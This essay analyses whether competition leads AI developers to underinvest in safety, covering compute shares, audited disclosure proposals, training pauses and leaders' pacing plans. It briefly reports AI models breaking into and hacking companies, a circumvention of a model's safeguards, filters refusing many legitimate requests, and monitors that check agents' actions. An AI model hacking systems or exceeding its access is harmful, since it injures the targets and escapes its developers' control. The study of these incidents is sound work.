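Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in a draft of its prospectus and described the returns on that research as unclear, according to an Indian Express report based on Reuters' review of the draft. Anthropic also said in the draft that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. A single project would face the same conflict. But Anthropic told investors that it needed a continuous series of new models to remain competitive,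 and a single project would not face that pressure.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ten months later it disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to 20 percent.

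One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had 100 units of chips in July 2023 and its capacity doubled every year, it would have had 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the four years. Reserving 20 units each year would give safety about 5 percent of the four-year total, and only 2.5 percent in the final year. Reserving 5 units each year would give it about 1.3 percent of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise and still given safety a small and shrinking share of its compute.

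The team got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra compute between budget meetings, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

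OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and his sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares in the company. Their account has some public support, since Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. He did not give a figure, so the claim that the team never came close to 20 percent rests on the anonymous sources.

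Competition may have contributed to the shortage, but Kahn's sources mostly described a struggle for influence inside OpenAI. Five of them said the problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources said that once Sutskever was no longer involved, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its compute. Critics accused OpenAI of putting product launches ahead of safety, and competition with rivals may have been one reason for the hurry. But teams in a single project would also compete for a limited budget, and the safety team could lose.

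OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, within the company. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's criticism by promising more safety work, and said they would emphasise testing models under development over theoretical work on making future models safe. Some of the 25 may have moved to that testing, so we can't tell from the team's closure how much OpenAI's total safety work changed.

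The decisions may also have reflected Altman's own priorities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* summarises a later *New Yorker* profile based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Asked why so many safety researchers had left, Altman said his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety. If that is why he gives such work a low priority, removing OpenAI's competitors would not necessarily change that. One remark in an interview is thin evidence, though, and OpenAI accepted real delays for safety in 2026.

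Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had shifted resources towards safety while pausing some of its training. The 20 percent figure that OpenAI gave for monitoring that month is a fraction of the monitored work alone, so it is not the share of OpenAI's resources that goes to safety. It is also unrelated to the company's 2023 promise.

### Staff

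Anthropic was recently moving 100 or more people into alignment, security and related work, more than the whole Superalignment team had when it closed. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so these people would be about 2 percent of the total and a larger fraction of the technical staff.

The effect of these moves depends on how many people were already working in these areas. Adding 100 people would be a 25% increase if there were 400 before, and a 10% increase if there were 1,000.

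Staff numbers are also a less accurate measure of safety effort than they used to be, because AI agents do much of the work. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI had counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Suppose a company with that ratio has 100 employees, 10 of them in safety, and that an agent-workday is worth a human workday. If everyone uses agents equally, safety gets 10 percent of the work. If each safety employee uses only one agent-workday per day, safety's share falls to 5 percent, and if each uses ten, it rises to 27 percent.

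Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, or nearly six for every employee. With that many agents, the compute available to safety researchers may matter as much as their number. The share of AI-run research that went to safety, 12 percent, may therefore be a better measure of Anthropic's safety effort than its safety headcount, though that figure comes from just one week.

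| Developer and date | Figure | What it is a fraction of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date, to be used over four years | OpenAI's public promise |
| OpenAI, July 2023 to May 2024 | Never close to 20% | The same compute | Anonymous sources in Kahn |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | About 25 people | Not a fraction (the team's size when it closed) | Kahn |
| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | 6% | Compute for AI research and development | Anthropic |
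| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | 12% | Compute for AI research and development carried out by AI | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | More than 100 people moved, after dozens earlier | The 100 are about 2% of all employees | Mathur for the moves, thezvi for the total |

These figures cover only two American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research organisation estimates the compute that five developers use, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), but the estimates do not separate safety research from other uses. Anthropic may well give safety an unusually large share, because its founders included safety researchers who left OpenAI over its direction. If so, 6 percent would be a poor guide to the rest of the industry, including Chinese developers.

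### Why the figures are hard to compare

Developers define safety work differently, and one company may use several definitions. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The staff Anthropic moved went to a similarly broad set of teams, but the examples of safety work that Infobae lists for the 6 percent compute figure are all types of research. Dividing the number of people Anthropic moved by its number of researchers would therefore not give a comparable figure.

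Monitoring is especially hard to classify. An automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before the agent carries it out. A second system reviews records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. Counting this compute as safety research could raise the safety share even if the company did no new research. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The figure is actually the share of research compute that went to safety research such as interpretability.

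The choice of denominator can change a company's safety share as much as the definition of safety can. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, gives an example of how a hypothetical company might divide its compute. Capability research takes 64 percent, research with little effect on capability takes 4 percent, and classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse take another 4 percent. Most of the rest serves customers or is idle. The table shows the safety shares this company could report, assuming all its non-capability research is safety research.

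| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capability research | All research compute | 6% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | All research compute plus the classifiers | 11% |

The company could nearly triple its reported safety share without reassigning any chips. The example is hypothetical, although the 6 percent in the table happens to match Anthropic's figure.

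The fraction of training compute that goes to safety also depends on what counts as training. In its breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each released model, leaving out the experiments that prepared for it. If training compute covers only those final runs, a developer that spends a lot on experiments could report safety as a large fraction of its training compute but a small fraction of its research compute.

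Some alignment work also improves products. A developer could reasonably count the training that made OpenAI's InstructGPT popular with users as alignment, product development or both. This matters for whether a single project would do more safety work, because competition gives developers a reason to do work that customers value. A company that devotes a large share of its compute and staff to safety could be using most of that share for work that its rivals also find profitable.

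Developers choose which figures to publish, and their choice may depend on the audience. Anthropic's September post appeared while politicians and rival executives were debating whether to slow AI development, so the company had a reason to look responsible. In its prospectus, it had a reason to appeal to investors. thezvi thinks the public version of the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both documents may be accurate, but neither is neutral evidence of how much the company cares about safety.

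### Audited disclosures of compute

The AI Futures Project proposes that independent auditors check what companies say about their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes regular reports that would separate compute for capability research, safety research and serving customers. The project wants these disclosures mainly to support pacing, and Dean and Larsen combine them with a cap on compute for capability research. Audited reports would also make safety shares easier to compare. If the reports began before a merger, outsiders could see whether the merged project gave a larger share of its compute to safety than the separate companies had.

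Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a company would log every job that runs on its chips and how long it took. For research jobs, it would also record the owner, code and data. For jobs that run a model, it would record which model and how much text the model processed. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimate how many chips were idle. It would then use AI and human judgment to classify the work, and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the errors. An outside auditor would verify the results.

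Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the results in documents where false statements can be penalized. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties.

The hardest part is deciding which work counts as safety. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic used a looser rule, counting work as capability if it advanced both aims equally. A project that mainly improved safety but also made models slightly better could count as safety in Anthropic's figures and as capability in audited figures that used Dean and Larsen's rule. Anthropic's 6 percent for safety would probably be lower under the stricter rule.

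Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend a strict definition of safety work in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather misclassify some safety work as capability than let a company relabel capability work as safety. They also consider work that uses little compute too small to matter. That makes sense for limiting the speed of AI progress, but a lot of safety research may use little compute, so disclosures that follow these rules could miss much of a company's safety effort.

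Dean and Larsen also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a company had mislabelled 10 percent of its non-capability compute, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. A random sample would probably reveal large deceptions, provided readers can recognise a capability project from its description.

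An audit of a company's compute records cannot catch work that is missing from them. Lifland stresses that auditors would have to check for chips outside their view as well as the accuracy of the reported allocation. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about companies using outside compute, and they think a determined company could cheat their basic method. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it is more than the 4 percent that goes to non-capability research in their example. The audits could then confirm a big shift away from capability research but miss a doubling of the safety share.

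Larsen and Dean wrote in a post announcing the plan that they published it quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and that they were not very confident in any particular detail.

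## Whether competitive position changes how much developers invest in safety

Without audited figures, outsiders have to judge a developer's safety effort by its visible actions, such as pausing training, holding back a model or moving staff. If competition reduces this effort, a developer should do more when it has a long lead and less after a competitor overtakes it. Developers' conduct since 2023 fits that prediction in some cases and contradicts it in others. In nearly every case, something else happened at the same time that could explain the decision.

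### Companies compared at the same moment

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own standards. The contrast in the headline fits the prediction, because OpenAI was about to release Astra, one of the strongest models in the world, and Meta was trailing. But a headline is weak evidence about Meta, which may have slowed some of its work without announcing it.

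Meta had a reason to be careful too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by four companies' AI models that came to light between July and September. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the strongest models, both paused some training. Meta said that a misconfiguration during a test by the security firm Irregular had given its model internet access. Google's model hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

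Four companies had broadly similar failures, and the two leaders announced the strongest responses. This comparison best supports the prediction, but OpenAI's incident was also the largest, and its written policy committed it to pausing. Money does not explain the difference well, since Google and Meta have large advertising profits and could probably afford a pause more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic.

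The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic that August did not last. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, but by 2 September it had disclosed its own pause. The two companies may have differed more in when they talked about slowing down than in what they did.

The contrast between Google and Anthropic later that autumn is also weaker than it looks. While Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next model, Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* says that Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability, and ranked third among all models. But techtrenches.dev points out that Anthropic also released models, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic had delayed an early stage of work on a later model, so the fair comparison is with when Google started pretraining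 its own next model, which a product launch does not show.

### Single companies over time

Following one company over several years removes some of these differences, because its founders, culture and funding sources vary less over time than between companies.

OpenAI's history only partly fits the prediction. When it made its 20 percent promise to the Superalignment team in July 2023, GPT-4 was widely considered the best model available. OpenAI was therefore in a good position to keep the promise, but it reportedly fell far short. By April 2025 rivals were much closer, and OpenAI had reportedly cut the time for safety testing from months to days. People involved blamed competition, as the prediction implies.

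OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, according to KTVU, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in October, after Anthropic filed its prospectus, that Anthropic again had clearly the best product, thanks to Opus 5.5, so OpenAI was losing ground when it halted the rollout. This is the opposite of what the prediction implies, because a developer that cut corners whenever a rival passed it would have hurried the model out.

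Anthropic's record is a little closer to the prediction. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, months ahead of competitors by Amodei's account, and delayed their general release until June. Its position weakened in the third quarter. According to thezvi, people disliked three of its models in a row and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. During this period, Anthropic first said that it did not need to slow down. After Opus 5.5 restored its position, it delayed pretraining and moved more staff to safety work.

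However, Anthropic also loosened its commitments while it was ahead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says Anthropic dropped a promise not to proceed with a model if doing so would be dangerous, and gave competition as a reason. Anthropic made that change in February, the same month it first had Mythos-class models. A company that is ahead can still plan for losing its lead, so a lead of a few months may not remove much of the pressure from rivals.

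Whether Anthropic became more careful also depends on which of its actions people count. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reproduces a critical list made in October by Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. The list includes deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weakened commitments, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law on AI safety. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He called the compute deals and research spending ordinary business, and conceded that the company could have handled some other matters better.

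Both lists can be accurate, because a company in a strong position has more money and can do more safety work and more capability research without changing the share of its spending that goes to safety.

| Developer and period | Competitive position | What it did | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 to May 2024 | Well ahead at first | Promised a safety team 20% of its compute, but reportedly gave it far less | No |
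| OpenAI, by April 2025 | Rivals much closer | Reportedly cut safety testing from months to days | Yes |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | Ahead by several months, according to Amodei | Held back Mythos, but weakened its commitment to stop | Partly |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About to release Astra | Paused some training | Yes |
| Anthropic, August and early September 2026 | Losing ground to OpenAI | Said it did not need to slow down, then disclosed a pause | Partly |
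| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Behind Anthropic, according to thezvi | Paused training again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| Anthropic, October and November 2026 | Ahead, according to thezvi | Delayed pretraining and moved staff to safety work | Yes |

Incidents predict OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 better than the size of its lead does. It paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face and again in September after further breaches, although its competitive position had worsened in between. Incidents explain Anthropic's conduct less well, since Amodei said that none prompted the company's delay to pretraining.

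Public pressure also grew quickly that autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and posted his criticisms on 8 September. According to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, the posts drew more than 100 million views. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after they appeared. He may have been writing it already, but Anthropic made its later decisions while politicians and the press were watching closely.

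Anthropic's stock market listing is harder to interpret. Mills argues that companies preparing to list need ever better models to justify their valuations, which would make them less cautious. But Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors in the prospectus. It listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion according to KTVU, and Amodei published the essay about the delay 11 days later. By then the company had plenty of money to spend on safety, but it also had new shareholders who might object to that spending.

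### Whether rivals gained from caution

If customers quickly leave a cautious developer, it should lose revenue, users or ranking after it holds something back. Anthropic's revenue figures show no obvious penalty. Its annual recurring revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its current rate, was $9 billion at the start of 2026 and $19 billion at the end of February. It had reached $30 billion by early April, according to thezvi's *AI #163*. Anthropic had been holding back Mythos for at least a month by then.

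But these figures are weak evidence of what the delay cost Anthropic. The public did not know about Mythos until April, so no customer could have left over its absence before then. Revenue might also have grown faster if Anthropic had released the model. Amodei wrote that a general release would have been "much more economically rational".

Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* raises two doubts about Anthropic's sacrifice in withholding Mythos. A company may call a model too dangerous to release to advertise its power, or because it lacks the compute to serve the model to everyone. Anthropic later told investors that demand for its compute had exceeded supply, which makes the second explanation plausible. If chips were the limit, withholding Mythos cost the company less than Amodei suggested, because serving it to the public would have taken chips away from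 other paying customers.

The delay shortened the time in which Anthropic could sell something its competitors lacked. Constantin reports that, by October, Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If no other rival matched Mythos sooner, Anthropic was ahead for about eight months and sold Mythos widely for only four of them.

Amodei gave a more direct example of rivals exploiting caution. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many legitimate requests, and he said competitors win business by advertising looser filters. He called this very painful for the company but gave no figure for the lost sales.

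In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. thezvi considers this poor growth by Anthropic's standards and says the company struggled relative to OpenAI. He attributes the slowdown mainly to unpopular models, a dispute over how Anthropic stores customers' data, and the quality of Astra. He does not list a safety pause among the main causes. OpenAI had the better quarter, although it was the first of the two to announce that it had stopped some training.

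OpenAI's ranking fell in the autumn, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the drop to caution. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 six days before OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had already lost its place by then. The August pause may have contributed, since it interrupted training of models that OpenAI meant to release.

It is too early to measure the commercial effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay. A model that starts pretraining in January will reach customers months later, so any loss of ranking or revenue would appear during 2027.

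### The race to the top

Competition may encourage investment in safety as well as discourage it. Amodei has argued for years that a company at the frontier can start a race to the top by showing that responsible practices are possible. He says other companies adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, and public reports on risk improve outside scrutiny. Recruitment is the most important part of his account. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

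This mechanism could make competing developers more careful than a single project. In the earlier example, a safety measure costs a developer $50 million directly and the developer values it at $40 million, so a developer without rivals skips it. If a developer with rivals would lose $10 million of business by adopting the measure but gain researchers worth $25 million, its benefits are $65 million and its costs are $60 million, so it adopts the measure.

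In the notation used earlier, a developer adopts a safety measure when V + B > C + R, where B is what it gains from recruits, customers and reputation. Merging the industry into one project removes both B and R, so it makes adoption more likely only for measures where R is larger than B.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety measures. In a review summarised by thezvi, Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write safety frameworks. California and New York later put the idea into law. Big Technology reported that soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 50 partners, OpenAI was planning a similar limited release for a cybersecurity product. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

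These are mostly documents and promises, which are easier to copy than the work behind them. Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. When Anthropic weakened its commitment in February, some people asked why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic could not.

The mechanism favours practices that recruits and journalists can see. A long public report on a model's dangers may attract staff, but an expensive check during training may not, even if it prevents more harm. Customers may also reward less caution, as they seem to have done with the biology filters.

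thezvi objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so draws other companies into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. On that view, the industry moves faster towards a dangerous technology in exchange for precautions that would not be enough. Amodei accepts that leading speeds up the field and says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. His defence is that the company can pull others upward with more force when it is ahead.

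It is uncertain how much more influence a company has when it leads. Amodei acknowledges that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, and thezvi thinks this weakens the case for running both races. Yet Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If that comment is right, Anthropic would lose most of its influence once a rival overtook it, whereas on Amodei's milder view it could slow down, fall behind and still set an example.

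thezvi also doubts the recruitment evidence. People who want a job at Anthropic know that the company values a commitment to safety, so they may cite a safety practice when they really came for the pay or the research. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters. He thinks the effects are usually good, but they could fade if companies discovered the mistake.

### What departing employees say

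Coxon is the kind of researcher that the race to the top should attract and keep. He worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to Kim, left before his stock options vested. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A researcher who thinks even the most careful company is reckless has no better employer to move to, so threatening to leave for a rival no longer puts pressure on the company.

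Giving up the options suggests that Coxon was sincere. His account is weaker evidence about what either company would do without rivals, because a company can hurry out of ambition or desire for profit as well as out of fear of competitors.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and blamed mainly the company's culture. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objected to its habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought the pace made this nearly impossible to change from inside. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs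 to slow down.

People who want a single project would expect competition to produce this kind of haste. But another of Robinson's complaints is hard to blame on rivals. He wrote that in three and a half years he never knowingly met a colleague with experience in aircraft safety or running nuclear reactors. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that the companies should hire such people. A dozen safety engineers would cost OpenAI very little and would hardly delay its next model. A company that does not hire them either sees little value in their expertise or has not thought of it, and a merger would fix neither problem. The slow planning and layers of backup that Robinson also wants would cost much more, and competition could explain why OpenAI lacks those.

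People who resign in protest probably aren't typical of the staff, though some who stay share their doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that employees continually discuss whether their companies should stop.

### Why nobody can estimate the effect yet

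Only about five American companies compete at or near the frontier, and they have rarely gone through different events at different times. Between June and November 2026, four of them disclosed hacks by their models, employees resigned publicly, the White House intervened, the lead changed hands, and Anthropic went public. Any of these could have changed a company's safety efforts, and several happened within weeks of each other.

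Caution also affects how far ahead a company is. Holding back Mythos shortened Anthropic's lead, so a study that compared lead and safety in the same month could find that careful companies have smaller leads, which might be mistaken for evidence that a lead makes companies careless. Leads are also partly secret. From February to April, Anthropic had a model that few outsiders knew about, so a ranking based on public products would have misplaced the company.

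A better test would need every developer to report its safety share regularly under the same rules, along with results from a common set of tests on their internal models. Researchers could then look for moments when a developer's position changed for reasons unrelated to its own safety work, such as a surprise release by a rival. Suppose the overtaken developer's safety share falls from 6 to 4 percent over the next quarter, while the shares of developers that kept their positions fall from 6 to 5 percent. The extra fall of one percentage point would be an estimate of the effect of being overtaken.

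One such event would prove little, because with five developers, the overtaken company has a 1 in 5 chance of making the largest cut by luck. The chance of this happening after both of two independent events would be 1 in 25.

In June 2026 the White House used export controls to force Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and a week later they were still unavailable, according to thezvi in *AI #173*. This was the closest thing in 2026 to a sudden outside change in a developer's competitive position, and it had nothing to do with how much Anthropic had chosen to spend on safety research. But it is a poor test of whether competitive position affects that spending. The government acted because someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, so the order also gave Anthropic a direct reason to work on safety.

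Even good data on these companies would cover only leads of a few months. Researchers could learn whether a developer six months ahead is more careful than one three months ahead, but they would have to extrapolate a long way to predict what a developer with no rivals would do.

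## What AI leaders say they would do if rivals slowed down

Nobody can observe a frontier developer without rivals, but the leaders of several have said what they would do if competition eased. Many say they would be more careful if the others were too. These statements come from the people who make the decisions, and they support the claim that competition holds back safety. How strongly they support it depends on exactly what each leader made conditional on rivals, and on whether the leader gave up anything by making the promise.

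### Written policies

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would leave one fewer competitor, which would bring the field closer to a single project. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. In October 2026 thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best product, and OpenAI kept competing with it. OpenAI could reply that having the best product doesn't mean being close to AGI, or that Anthropic was no more careful than OpenAI.

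In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind its August 2026 pause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The exception makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's unprotected model already helps anyone plan a cyberattack, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model prevents few attacks. The exception makes less sense for misalignment, because a second system that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger from the first.

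Semafor reported in February 2026 that under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the company reasons that safety commitments are hard to sustain when they do not bind competitors, so restraint by one company may defeat its own purpose. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could argue that it almost never has a significant lead.

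Anthropic told investors much the same about pacing in its October prospectus. On thezvi's reading, the company will admit independent evaluators on its own, but considers the rest of pacing useless unless the whole industry takes part. It also says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

Anthropic's sales help explain this position. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic alone released nothing for six months, all its models would be at least six months old, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. Customers could switch to competitors' newer models, which they couldn't do if every developer paused releases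 for those six months.

Anthropic also admits in its prospectus that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI even though it concedes that safety may fall behind.

### Amodei's three steps

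In the summer of 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in AI development, with checks on compliance. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. In July, AI company employees asked the US government to pace AI development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, according to Constantin.

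Amodei took up the letter's phrase on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

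Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, but Amodei made limits on progress depend on the other companies. He did not want to wait for legislation, although he said some forms of coordination would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. He thought the evaluators would help because they could confirm that each company was doing what it claimed.

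Amodei's other condition is that democracies keep as large a lead as possible over authoritarian countries such as China. He thinks the lead gives them room to slow down, and he considers a worldwide pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He therefore supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and strengthening protection against model theft. Merging the American companies would make an agreement among them unnecessary but would not satisfy this condition.

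In November Amodei added a promise that does not mention rivals. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, it would stop. A company in that position keeps going in the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so Amodei is claiming that Anthropic would behave differently. His claim is hard to reconcile with the February policy, unless he means that no amount of extra time or care would make AI safe, rather than that one particular model is dangerous.

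### How other leaders replied

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman did not say how much OpenAI would slow down, and Musk did not mention any particular policy.

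Musk had already proposed, in a July interview with The Economist, that developers give competitors early access to their models to check for security risks, according to Business Standard. A single project would have no competitors to do this.

Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, also praised Amodei's essay and connected it to his own proposal from July. Hassabis wants an industry-wide body to test frontier models before release and perhaps coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. No company would then have to slow down first.

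### Pachocki's two proposals

In September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Pachocki (2026) went further than most of his peers, writing in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling here means using ever more compute to train more capable models. He added that broader interventions were required, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. But he did not define "as needed", and Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that the essay announced no immediate slowdown.

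The essay also describes competitive pressure from inside a developer. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that he did not mean researchers should collectively accelerate this work greatly. Race models describe a company that would prefer everyone to go slower but goes fast because the others do.

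He also gave a non-commercial reason for speed. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. This argument would weaken if rivals slowed down, although defenders would still have to deal with existing models and with anyone who secretly trained a dangerous one.

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on a test drawn from the company's own code, where a lower score means better prediction. The table's last column converts each score into the average probability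 the model gave to the correct next piece of text, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or event | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

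Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that the range in the last row is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants. Developers would also have to agree on what lifts the limit. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Altman backed the idea, but The Vanguard USA found no report of any other developer agreeing to it.

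Companies could get around such a limit. Reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer at the limit could move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and keep improving its model. Developers also use different test data, and one could pick a harder test to appear further from the limit. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reasoning and that test data differ, and he proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

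OpenAI has already made a small sacrifice by publishing its own scores without waiting for others. Pachocki wrote that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that concern.

### Leaders who reject a slowdown

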